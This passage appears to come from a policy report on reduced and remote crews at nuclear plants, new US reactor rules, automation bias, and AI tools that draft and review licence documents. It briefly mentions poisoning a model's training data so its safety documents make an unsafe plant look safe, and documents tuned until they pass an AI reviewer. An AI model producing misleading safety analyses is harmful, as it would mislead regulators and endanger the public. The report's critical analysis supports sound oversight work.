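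The HSE method is quicker and cheaper than the NRC's because a site doesn't have to build a simulator or run trials. But it relies on the team's judgement of what they could do in an accident, and people predict their own behaviour badly. A nuclear plant could use it to find obvious problems before paying for simulator time. For an AI tool, the team should go through each accident twice, once with the tool working and once with it giving a wrong answer.

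Licence Condition 36 of every British nuclear site licence also requires the company to maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. The company must control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety, and grade the change by the harm it could do if planned badly. To meet this duty, companies keep a *nuclear baseline*, a record of the posts and skills they need for safety, and compare proposed changes with it.

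A plant would violate the US table if it ran a shift with three licensed operators instead of four, but not if it lost its last expert on feedwater pumps. The British duty covers both cases because it applies to engineers and maintenance staff as well as to the control room. However, it gives less certainty, because the company writes its own baseline and the regulator has to judge whether that baseline is adequate.

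The British approach suits AI because the tools are likely to reduce staff gradually. Suppose three engineers who screen condition reports retire over four years, and the plant replaces none of them because the program is working well. Each decision looks minor, but under a proper management of change process, someone would check the baseline at the first vacancy and ask who would screen the reports if the program stopped, because the people who could answer may have left by the third.

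## Getting smaller crews and remote operation approved

A British nuclear company sets its own staffing levels and has to convince the regulator that they are adequate. The United States is moving the same way for new reactors under Part 53, which has been in force since 29 April 2026. On 1 May, the NRC proposed Part 57, a set of rules for very small reactors, some of which might have nobody on site. Neither set of rules was written for existing plants, which still need an exemption to run with fewer licensed operators than the 1983 table requires.

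### From a fixed crew to a staffing plan

Part 53 covers almost any kind of new reactor, large or small. Applicants support their staffing plans with much the same analysis that the NRC expects for an exemption, assigning each safety function to a person, a machine or a natural process such as convection, but they no longer have to explain first why the normal rule should not apply. In the version the NRC proposed in 2024, an applicant could also leave out the shift technical advisor if it showed how the crew would get engineering help.

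Part 53 divides plants by whether people must act to limit some accidents. If they must, the plant is an "interaction-dependent mitigation" facility, and the NRC licenses each operator individually. A "self-reliant mitigation" facility limits accidents without human action, so it may use generally licensed reactor operators, who all work under a single general licence. The NRC approved the final rule in March, after counting 915 separate comments in 152 submissions on the proposed rule (NRC, 2026).

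Part 57 would make the same division under plainer names, *operator-dependent* and *operator-independent*. The NRC explains its reasons in detail in the proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which makes it a good guide to what a company would have to show when asking for a very small or remote crew.

### Which reactors could use Part 57

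The proposed rule would require an applicant to meet two entry criteria, one for the radiation dose from an accident and one for the amount of fuel, instead of a limit on power.

The dose to any member of the public from the analysed accident must not exceed 1 rem (10 millisieverts), about three years' worth of natural background radiation in the United States. The analysis assumes damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material, the highest permitted leak rate, the failure of one safety-related component and unfavourable weather. It also assumes that the person is standing where the dose outside the site would be highest and that nobody tells them to move.

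Applicants could choose how severe an accident to analyse. In the simpler method, they assume a very large release, however unlikely, and accept that they may need a bigger site to keep the dose below the limit. The other method uses the worst accident that is credible for the design, which takes more analysis but can justify a closer site boundary and fewer safety-related components. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries and different components classified as safety-related.

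The reactor also cannot contain more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined. The large reactors the NRC examined hold about 71 to 154 tons at the start of a fuel cycle. Less fuel means less decay heat and less radioactive material to release, which gives some protection against accidents that the analysis missed. The NRC asked for comments on whether to replace this limit with one based on heat.

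Applicants would also have to show that the reactor has certain design features. For example, its power must fall by itself when the temperature rises, and passive systems must keep the fuel cool even after an earthquake or a loss of power.

Part 57 still appears to be a proposal. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reported on two notices the agency published that day, neither of which was the final rule. A company should therefore not sign staffing contracts based on the May proposal.

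### Two kinds of operator

What an operator would have to do to qualify depends on whether the plant needs operator action to stay within the dose limit:

| | Plant needs no operator action | Plant needs operator action |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | General licence, with no personal application | Individual NRC licence |
| Medical examination | Not required | Required |
| Training programme | NRC inspects it but does not approve it in advance | NRC approves it |
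| Examination | Company gives it, using methods the NRC has approved | Company may give it, but the NRC makes the licensing decision |
| Fitness for duty | Company may write its own programme | Company follows one of two NRC programmes |

A company using generally licensed operators would report their names to the NRC once a year. It would still have to base their training on an analysis of the job, retrain them and keep them in practice. The NRC could bar an individual from working under the general licence. For either kind of operator, a company could use a partial simulator or the plant itself instead of a full control room simulator, if it showed that this met the training requirements.

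Nobody can safely trigger a dangerous fault in a real reactor to see whether the operator notices a wrong diagnosis. A company that trains people on the plant itself would therefore still need some kind of simulator to test them for automation bias.

At every Part 57 plant, whichever kind of operator it used, the displays would have to show the state of the safety functions, any damage to the core, the condition of the barriers and any leak of radioactivity. The NRC adapted these requirements from the ones it introduced after Three Mile Island. The general requirement for a control room designed on up-to-date human factors principles would apply only where operators must act to keep doses within the limit, or where a credible operator or maintenance error could push doses above it.

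### Running a reactor from somewhere else

The proposal distinguishes three arrangements. *Remote monitoring* means that people outside the site boundary watch the plant's data but can't control the reactor. *Remote operation* means that they control it from outside the boundary. *Autonomous operation* means that the plant carries out its operating and safety functions without human intervention, outside commands or active control input, both in normal operation and in accidents. An applicant would have to describe the design features that make each arrangement possible. The NRC asked for public comment on remote and autonomous operation, so this part of the rule may change more than most.

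Only licensed people, or trainees in certain circumstances, could work the controls. Operators would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately. But the proposed definition of a control room would allow one outside the site, so an operator could be hundreds of miles away, and the shutdown button might not work if the connection failed.

If the connection works 99.9% of the time, each reactor would be out of contact for almost nine hours a year, or about 175 hours in total across a fleet of 20. An applicant has to show what the reactor does during that time. It can shut itself down whenever contact is lost, which is simple and safe for the core, but an Arctic village might then lose its heat and electricity in winter. If the reactor keeps running, the applicant has to show that it can handle any fault alone until contact returns.

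A connection that fails without anyone noticing could be worse than one that fails visibly. If the last readings stay on the screen, the reactor will look steady even if its condition has changed. The display should therefore show the age of each reading and sound an alarm when readings stop arriving. The plant would also need a cybersecurity programme, because an attacker who can alter the readings can mislead the operator without tampering with the reactor itself.

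Remote staff can't smell hot oil or see a puddle under a flange, as field operators can. The NRC clearly expects some sites to have no staff, because the proposal would require unstaffed sites that use more highly enriched fuel to check their stock of it every six months instead of every twelve. The NRC also doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at Part 57 plants, and would rely on targeted inspections. A company that wants an unstaffed site should explain who or what will find the defects that people now notice as they walk past.

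Part 57 would also allow *load following*, in which the plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. The NRC says its existing rules do not permit this. The plant would need automatic controls, protective features or a qualified person watching, so that a request for more power could not push the reactor beyond its safe limits. If an AI program at a data centre sent the signals, an error in that program could change the reactor's power without an operator approving the change.

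### One operator for several reactors

Each applicant would propose a staffing number for its plant, support it with human factors analysis and get the NRC's approval. The approved number would become a condition of the plant's licence, and changing it would require a licence amendment. The pro-nuclear newsletter *NRC Part 57* suggested that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet remotely, with nobody on site, but the NRC's explanation of the staffing requirements gives no such ratio.

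Average workload is a poor basis for that number. Suppose one operator oversees 20 reactors, and each needs attention six times a year for two hours. That comes to 240 hours of work, less than 3% of the year. But if a storm cuts all 20 reactors off from the grid at once and each needs ten minutes of checks, the operator reaches the last one after more than three hours. A faulty software update could also make a fleet of identical reactors need attention all at once, and it might corrupt the displays too.

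The operator would probably use a program to decide which reactor to check first. If the program wrongly ranked the reactor in trouble last, the operator would miss the problem for three hours, which is an omission error. An operator who has had almost nothing to do for months is also likely to be out of the loop. NuScale's trials, in which three people handled faults on twelve simulated reactors, suggest that a small crew can do this kind of work with good displays. But all three people were in the same room, their displays worked most of the time, and they didn't have to rely on a remote connection.

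An applicant should therefore base the staffing plan on the worst event that can affect several reactors at once, and test the plan with the ranking program giving a wrong answer. The plan should also cover what happens when the supplier changes that program, because the licence would fix the number of operators even though the tests used to justify it could be of software the plant no longer uses. The simplest safeguard is to name the tested version in the plan and require a new assessment for each update.

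### Working hours and fitness for duty

Current US rules limit the working hours of people who operate or maintain important equipment on site. Part 57 would extend these limits to people who do or direct the same work from a remote centre. This would close a gap in the rules, since operators get just as tired when they work remotely.

However, an operator-independent plant could opt out of the federal fitness-for-duty rules and write its own rules on fatigue, alcohol and drugs. The NRC would also allow this where no credible operator or maintenance error could cause a dose above the limit. A person overseeing 20 reactors alone at night might then have less protection against overwork than a member of a conventional crew.

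The NRC describes the problems of small crews well when it explains the new programme it would offer for Part 57 plants. Members of a small, isolated group may be reluctant to report a colleague or challenge an unsafe practice, and the NRC cites research indicating that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. The agency suggests that outsiders could help by observing the group over video. This might also help catch AI errors, if the outside observer formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

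Random drug and alcohol tests also work badly when there are few people to test. The number of tests each year would have to equal at least half the workforce, so a site with four employees would need at least two. Colleagues could easily guess when the next one was due. Plants that can't keep the tests unpredictable would have to join a pool with workers from other companies.

The NRC is also revising its older rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal published in the summer as possibly the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. An existing plant should check the current text of the staffing, licensing and working-hours rules before it begins analyzing a crew change.

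### What supporters and critics disagree about

Cost is the main reason developers want smaller crews. Radiant, for example, is developing a reactor called Kaleidos that produces one megawatt of electricity, or about 7,900 megawatt-hours a year if it runs 90% of the time. Keeping one shift post filled around the clock takes at least five people. If each costs $150,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the post adds about $95 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, it adds about ten cents. Filling the four licensed operator posts that the 1983 table requires for a single reactor would make a one-megawatt reactor too expensive in most places.

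Supporters also argue that the rules should match the harm a reactor can do. According to the NRC, several of them asked for an approach like the one it uses for research reactors, some of which have operated for decades on university campuses. The comparison is reasonable when it concerns how much radioactivity a small reactor could release, but it is weaker support for remote operation, because a research reactor normally has an operator in the control room whenever it is running.

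The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how it discounts future savings. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much smaller crews would save. It also rises with the number of applicants. The agency hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application.

Critics worry about how much of the safety case would rest on the applicant's own judgement. Part 57 would let an applicant redefine some of the rule's terms, including "safety-related", if its safety analysis justified the change. *Proposed Part 57*, the NRC's list of the rule's main features, presents this as a flexibility for applicants. But the definition of "safety-related" determines which equipment gets the strictest treatment, and a component that no longer meets it may also get less attention from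 the people and programs that sort condition reports.

There may also be less independent review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which wanted an extra engineer in the first NuScale crews, would focus on the novel parts of each Part 57 application. The Vanguard USA reported that the NRC narrowed the committee's role in November 2026. A remote crew would surely count as novel in the first application but might not in later ones.

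The argument over untested designs extends to a related rule. In October 2026, the NRC made it easier for applicants to use results from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported nearly 140 submissions on the rule. Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. Their objections included the loss of independent civilian oversight and different thresholds for acceptable risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage confirming that safety standards would not change.

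Demonstration reactors could provide the operating evidence that new designs now lack, so the rule may help to answer the critics. But the evidence has to come from the kind of operation being proposed. A year of safe running with engineers in the next room would provide a lot of evidence about the fuel and the cooling system, but very little about whether one person 500 miles away would notice a false reading.

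### If safety needs no human action, does automation bias still matter?

The argument for smaller crews depends on the idea that if the reactor shuts down and cools itself, an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis can't cause an accident by failing to act. The argument is sound for this kind of omission error. Suppose a pump stops, the program shows normal flow, and the operator does nothing for an hour. If the passive cooling works as designed, the company loses some electricity production and may have to make a repair, but the public is safe.

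The argument that a plant needs no human action is weaker for commission errors, because such a plant can still be vulnerable to a wrong action. At Three Mile Island, for example, the reactor would have been better off if the crew had left the emergency cooling water alone.

The NRC recognises this in parts of the proposal. The requirement for a well-designed control room would apply wherever a credible operator or maintenance error could exceed the dose limit. But a plant would count as operator-independent, and so could use generally licensed operators, based only on whether it *needs* anyone to act. An applicant that relies on not needing operator action should also show that no command or combination of commands from the control desk can disable the passive cooling or stop the shutdown. If the operator can override either, automation bias still matters for every event in which a program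 might advise doing so.

Maintenance is the other weak point, because passive cooling depends on clear air ducts, sound fuel and correctly positioned valves. In an invented example, a small reactor produces 10 megawatts of heat at full power and, an hour after shutdown, about 100 kilowatts. Clean ducts can carry away 150 kilowatts, but half-blocked ones can carry away only 75, so the reactor slowly heats up, though some designs could tolerate the extra heat. If a program classifies three reports of debris on the air inlet as routine housekeeping and nobody reads them, the plant no longer matches its safety analysis. This can happen without any operator error in the control room, and the display may look normal until the cooling is needed.

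Automation bias at such a plant therefore matters most among the engineers and planners who look after the passive features. They would not be licensed operators, and the staffing plan would not specifically address their use of AI. The company should protect reports on those features in the same way as reports on safety equipment, described earlier, with an independent human judgement on each one.

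The dose limit also does not cover some kinds of harm. It applies to the public, so a worker who opens the wrong valve on a program's advice could be badly hurt while the public dose stays below the limit. A community that loses its only source of heat in winter may be in danger even though the reactor is safe.

The NRC proposes to let generally licensed operators depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency when public safety requires it, as senior operators can now. It doesn't expect them to need this authority, but accepts that it can't predict every scenario. In an event nobody had foreseen, the operator would have no procedure to follow and little relevant experience, and so would be more likely to accept whatever a program suggested. These operators would also have met less demanding licensing requirements than conventional operators, and might have had no full simulator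 in which to practise using the authority. Giving it to them is hard to defend except on the ground that such an event will almost never happen.

### Nuclear guidance on AI

None of these reactor rules specifically addresses AI. A plant could operate autonomously using physics and simple controllers, without AI. A chat program that advises a remote operator might strongly influence what the operator does without making the plant autonomous. Companies therefore have to look elsewhere for guidance on AI, and most of what they find is general.

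In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI in nuclear work. The regulators advise companies to consider how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without a person. A search tool whose results an engineer checks would therefore need less scrutiny than a program that moves a valve. They also want companies to apply established safety engineering, consider how people will work with the system, and manage it throughout its life, because its performance may change after installation.

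These principles are sensible, but they are not binding and don't specify how many wrong diagnoses a crew may accept or how many crews a plant should test. They can also understate a program's autonomy. A program that only gives advice scores low on autonomy, even if staff accept its advice every time and it is therefore making the decisions in practice.

The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan uses a similar scale, ranging from AI that gives people insights to AI that makes decisions without human involvement. A 2024 study for the agency found gaps in how its existing guides apply to AI, both in guides that assume a person will carry out an action and in those on testing, training and human factors. A company replacing operators with software would most need help with these subjects. The strategic plan runs until September 2027, and its successor would be a natural place to explain how the NRC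 intends to fill the gaps.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies on its existing rules, which set goals instead of prescribing methods. A company must show that it has reduced risks so far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not it uses AI. The regulator can therefore ask about automation bias without waiting for a new rule, but the company may not know what answer the regulator will accept. The IAEA's safety guide on human factors engineering dates from 2019, before chat programs were in general use. It gives good advice on testing designs with the people who will use them, but it is binding only in countries that adopt it.

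### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among binding laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law defines much as researchers do.

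The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention nuclear plants, but it includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and the Act has no general exemption for nuclear power. The Act therefore probably covers some AI in nuclear plants, depending on what the program does. A program that diagnoses a loss of cooling could well be a safety component, since its failure might endanger people. A tool that searches old reports or edits drafts probably isn't, because the Act excludes many systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. A program that sorts condition reports is harder to classify because it resembles office software, but a sorting error can leave a fault in a safety pump unrepaired.

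The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this group of uses. They will generally apply to a system already in service by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A European plant that installs a diagnosis aid in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 14, unless national nuclear rules require something similar.

Skitka's experiments give reason to doubt that awareness alone will achieve much, and a developer could satisfy the Act's wording on automation bias with just an on-screen warning. The Act has a stronger safeguard, which requires at least two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it. But this applies to certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, not to a program that locates leaks for a reactor crew.

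## Using AI to write and review safety documents

A company that wants approval for a smaller crew, or for any new reactor, has to justify it in documents that can run to thousands of pages. Applicants have begun to draft these documents with language models, and NRC staff have begun to use one to query their own files. Automation bias then affects engineers and regulators as well as operators, though they have months to find a mistake and an operator may have only minutes.

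### What the documents are for

A safety analysis sets out what could go wrong at a plant, how likely each event is, how much harm it could do, and which equipment and actions keep that harm within limits. The regulator's reviewers check its reasoning. In the United States, they need "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants a licence.

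Guerra and Khlaaf, in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), argue that the aim of licensing is for the people responsible for a risk to understand and control it, not to produce a document. They see writing the analysis as one way to achieve that aim.

Writing a safety document can reveal errors in a plant's design. For example, an engineer who has to write that a backup pump will start within 30 seconds of a power failure needs to check where the pump gets its electricity and how long the diesel generator takes to reach full speed. If the generator needs 25 seconds and the pump another 10, the claim is false and somebody has to change the design. If a language model copies the 30 seconds from a design specification instead, perhaps nobody will add up the times and find the error.

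### The Energy Department's demonstration

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI program had converted a safety document written for the department into the form the NRC wants. Companies can test a new reactor under the department's own authorisation, but the NRC licenses commercial plants. The program, Everstar's Gordian, started from the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, a design that exists only on paper. It produced 208 pages in a day. The department said that a team typically needs four to six weeks for the same task, but it did not run such a team for comparison.

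The 208 pages were only chapter 5 of a licence application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian also had access to the safety analyses for the Idaho laboratory site and for a reactor test facility there, along with the NRC's document database and federal regulations. Like the search tools described earlier, it retrieves passages and writes from them. Experts had written instructions specifying what each section needed and requiring Gordian to cite its sources.

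One expert then checked the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reported that the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth", but its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The program also identified gaps in its source documents.

Gordian was less reliable at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at a pressure of 6 to 7 megapascals and the safety limit is 8 (these figures are invented). A chapter that gives 8 as the top of the normal range leaves no margin between normal operation and the limit, even though every number in it matches a source.

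The department did not publish how many errors the expert found, how serious they were or how long the check took. Without the checking time, nobody can work out how much labor the program saves. If a team of four takes five weeks, it spends about 800 hours on 208 pages, or nearly four hours a page. If an expert can check a page in one hour, the program saves about three-quarters of that time. But the check could easily take four hours a page if the expert has to trace each number through its sources and redo the reasoning, and then the program saves nothing.

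The department next plans a scoring scheme for Gordian and a "reviewing agent", a second AI program that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance. It also wants a pilot with approved safety analyses from willing companies, which would be a good opportunity to count errors and hours.

### The errors in another draft

A separate test at Idaho National Laboratory shows more clearly what a checker has to find. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft program to write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in the laboratory's test facility. The program ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

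The program's draft gave the limit on leakage from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second, nearly twice the 5,500 in the design documents, so a building that exceeded the real limit could pass. The laboratory's safety analysts also found that the draft gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The draft described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, and it included bits of conversation between the program's AI agents.

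An expert will notice the stray conversation and the 600 megawatts at once. But 10,500 looks as plausible as 5,500, and only someone who opens the source will see that 10,500 is wrong. A reviewer who has just corrected several obvious errors may also feel she has been thorough.

Newer models did better with the same instructions. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reported the right leak rate, and Claude got full marks on all four of the researchers' measures. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. A reviewer who only checked the statements on the page would miss that omission. The comparison covered only one section, and these models can write something different each time.

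The program's settings also changed the draft's content. When Sinha Roy and colleagues let the program use source passages that matched the question only loosely, the draft included features that are common at nuclear sites but not clearly supported by the sources. With the strictest setting, the draft omitted real details, such as the wind and snow loads on the buildings. A regulator can't tell from the finished chapter which setting the applicant used.

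The analysts estimated that the draft would cut the work of writing the document by about half, but nobody timed the work. The Department of Energy cites a recent study from the same programme as evidence that savings of up to 50% are possible in both drafting and regulatory review. If the Department is referring to this study, the estimate covers only drafting.

### Time to check, and why people may not use it

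Stein, whose paper on AI in safety review was cited earlier, works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that generally favours nuclear power. He accepts that slow review has advantages over making decisions in an emergency, because reviewers have time to think, several layers of staff look at the same application, and they must write down their reasons.

He argues that these advantages can fade. The learned carelessness and loss of skill described earlier can build up over months or years while the agency still finishes as many reviews as before. An application is too long for anyone to fully absorb, so reviewers have a strong reason to let the program judge whether anything is missing. Each layer of staff may also leave the checking to another. Written reasons protect the public only if a person did the reasoning, but the record looks much the same when a reviewer pastes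 in the program's reasons.

The NRC's human factors guidance requires applicants to justify what they automate and show that people can take over. Stein wants the agency to hold its own reviewers to the same standard. Several of his proposed safeguards match those described for plants: a second person who forms a view before seeing the AI's, regular practice without AI, and one named person who answers for each judgement. He adds that the AI should link each finding to a requirement and a source document, so that the agency can trace one error through many reviews. He also says managers should not penalise people whose disagreement with the AI delays the schedule.

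He also wants the agency to record how often reviewers change the program's findings and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. It needs both figures to interpret a drop in changes. Suppose reviewers change 12% of findings in the first year and 3% in the third. The program may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. If they still catch 90% of the planted errors, improvement is the more likely explanation.

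A second judgement on every important finding takes hours from the people who are hardest to hire, so an agency that adopted AI to save time would be tempted to drop that safeguard first.

### The case for a ban, and the replies

Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that safeguards would be enough. They think a language model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors and omissions that even experts would struggle to find. They cite a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write sound arguments for a safety case, and no studies of how such automation affects the people supervising it. Guerra and Khlaaf add that an attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that its documents make an unsafe plant look safe.

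The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit all use of generative AI in that process. This ban might also rule out harmless uses, such as a program that only looks for inconsistent numbers.

The institute's argument is stronger than some of the figures it cites. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model each answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. But the test used deliberately difficult questions and gave the models no documents to consult, and a test score is not comparable with the probability that a pump will start. They also expect that checking AI-written documents properly will take longer than writing them without AI, partly because experienced programmers in a 2025 study took 19% longer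 with AI tools. That study is weak evidence about licensing engineers now, because it tested programmers using tools from early 2025.

Their point about understanding would hold even if a program wrote a perfect chapter, because the company's engineers would still not have worked through the plant to write it.

The Department of Energy, the NRC and the companies do not seem to have replied to the institute directly, but they have addressed the same worries. The department says its principle is "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that a program can find inconsistencies that might survive several rounds of human review, and that the gaps in the chapter came from incomplete source documents. FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating" AI output.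 Vendors promise traceable answers. NuScale is adopting Nuclearn's AtomAssist for its engineering and licensing information, and Nuclear Engineering International relayed the claim that AtomAssist will cut search times by up to 80%.

A checker can use citations to catch invented facts, but may not look at them. Automation bias weakens the step described as "experts validate", and none of these replies includes a measurement of how well experts do it.

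The demonstration's effect on understanding is easier to defend than the institute's argument implies, because people had already reasoned through the reactor's safety and the program mainly reorganised their work. The danger is greater when a program writes the first analysis itself, which is one of the department's longer-term plans.

The tests on nuclear documents show that AI can draft quickly and that at least one older model made errors that matter. The prediction that reviewers will miss more and more of these errors comes from studies of pilots, doctors and students. It is reasonable because the attentional explanation is not specific to cockpits, but nobody knows how large the effect would be in a licence review.

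The NRC could test fairly cheaply how AI summaries affect safety reviews. It could plant 20 errors in an old chapter of a safety document, half of them wrong numbers and half missing hazards. One group of reviewers would work with an AI summary and another without, and the agency would count the errors each group found and the hours it spent. Repeating the test after a year of everyday AI use would show whether habituation had set in.

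### The NRC's own tools

The NRC has moved cautiously. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), its chatbot, SimplifAI, launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model, and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. Staff don't have to use it. The NRC listed only four AI uses in its public inventory, while some departments listed hundreds. But its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that each entry grouped several uses and that most were still pilots. The agency was also comparing models from OpenAI and Google, using only public data.

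By September 2026, the NRC was also using Microsoft's Copilot and exploring AI for licensing, rulemaking and inspections. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said that AI does not replace expertise. She wants employees to know how to validate an output, how to challenge it and "when human judgment must prevail", according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. These limits are sensible, but they leave much to each employee's judgment. The agency's revised AI strategy, due within months, could list the decisions on which reviewers must reach their own conclusions before consulting AI.

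Carusone would consider AI a success if inspectors spent less time on administration, reviewers found information faster and newer employees could draw on decades of institutional knowledge. She added that these gains must not compromise the quality or independence of the NRC's decisions. But speed is much easier to measure than quality, and without a check such as planted errors, the agency may notice that work is faster but miss a decline in quality.

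Sall claimed in June that AI was already shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That may be true, but a May 2025 presidential order also required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so reviews would probably have become faster anyway. The NRC's Inspector General lists planning for AI and assessing its impact among the agency's main management challenges.

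### Fewer people to do the checking

The NRC is adopting these tools while it loses experienced staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* (28 September 2026) that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A 2024 law gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly, and award bonuses. GAO found that in two years the agency had used only the bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000.

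NRC officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a planning tool that would identify the most critical gaps. They have postponed the tool several times and now expect it by the end of 2026. The agency also had no measures for judging whether the new powers work. Three years earlier, GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had described difficulty hiring and keeping staff to license advanced reactors, so the problem is older than the recent departures.

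Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59. Many of those who left were senior experts, and he expected "interns and fellows" to replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The 2027 budget request would cut the staff by another 7%, to the equivalent of 2,606 full-time employees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

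Staff losses increase the need for AI and reduce the agency's ability to check its output. A reviewer who has read 30 containment analyses may sense that a leak rate is too high before she opens the source. A newcomer who learned the subject by asking SimplifAI has much less to compare the figure with. But an overworked reviewer without AI also misses errors, and a program that finds the right document in seconds could give her more time for difficult questions if managers don't fill that time with more applications.

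### When both sides use language models

A licence review works as an independent check only if the regulator can notice what the applicant missed. That is less certain if both use similar models and the same documents. Gordian searches the NRC's document database, and SimplifAI bases its answers on NRC documents. SimplifAI and the Idaho laboratory's drafting program both ran on OpenAI models.

Most writing on reactor safety concerns water-cooled reactors, which probably explains why the laboratory's program put boric acid in a gas-cooled design. A reviewing program trained on the same literature might not flag the boric acid. It might also miss a hazard more specific to gas-cooled designs, such as air entering through a broken pipe and reacting with hot graphite in the core. The applicant's program could omit this hazard and the regulator's program could still report that the chapter is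 complete, because both draw on the same past documents.

Suppose applicants' AI programs leave out 100 important points across many applications, and the NRC's AI-assisted review normally catches 90% of omissions. If the two programs' weaknesses are unrelated, 10 omissions get through. If 20 of the 100 are of a kind that neither program recognises, the review catches 72 of the other 80, and 28 get through. A test with ordinary planted omissions would still show a catch rate of 90%. The 20 is a guess, because there seems to be no published measurement of how far such programs share weaknesses in licensing work.

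The problem could also grow over time, because once the NRC accepts a chapter with an omission, the chapter joins the library that both sides search, and later programs can cite it as precedent. The Energy Department's planned reviewing agent could make this worse, because applicants would revise their documents until they passed one program's review and then send them to the NRC, which may be using a similar program. The NRC may also miss a wrong assumption in a department safety analysis that the program converted, because it has agreed to concentrate on new risks and design changes when it reviews reactors the department has already approved.

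Shared models are less of a problem when the task is finding contradictions. A program can compare every number in an application with its source, and it would probably have caught the leak rate of 10,500 more reliably than a tired person. Regulators have good reason to use AI for these comparisons, but they should be much more reluctant to rely on it to confirm that nothing is missing.

Using a different company's model would help only partly, since both models would still depend on the same NRC documents. It would be better for a reviewer to list the hazards of a new design from its physics and drawings before opening the application, and for the agency to do its own calculations on the most important hazards. Applicants could also declare which passages a program drafted, and with which version and settings, so that anyone who finds an error can search for others like it. US rules already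 require the information applicants submit to be complete and accurate in all material respects, whether a person or a program wrote it.

The NRC can also test directly whether the applicant understands its plant. NRC reviewers already meet with applicants' engineers, and they could ask the person who signed a chapter to explain, without the program's help, why the leak limit is 5,500 and what would happen at 10,500.

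## Policies for replacing workers in high-hazard industries

The NRC can judge whether a smaller crew would run a reactor safely, but it has no authority over what happens to the people who lose their jobs. Its staffing rules cover few jobs outside the control room. People in the railway, airline and chemical industries, where mistakes can also kill many people, have argued for years about how far companies may replace workers with machines. Some US states now require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI.

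When a plant replaces workers, they can lose their income, and a town that depends on the plant can lose jobs. The plant can also lose people whose knowledge or presence prevents accidents. These economic and safety harms often occur separately, so a policy can reduce one and do nothing about the other. If a plant lays off a records clerk because a search tool can do her work, she loses her income, but safety probably changes little. If the plant's best pump engineer retires on a full pension and nobody replaces him, no worker has lost any income, but the remaining staff may misdiagnose the next pump fault.

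### Two people on a train

US train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Today, an engineer usually drives while a conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads have begun to run trains with only an engineer. In July 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people.

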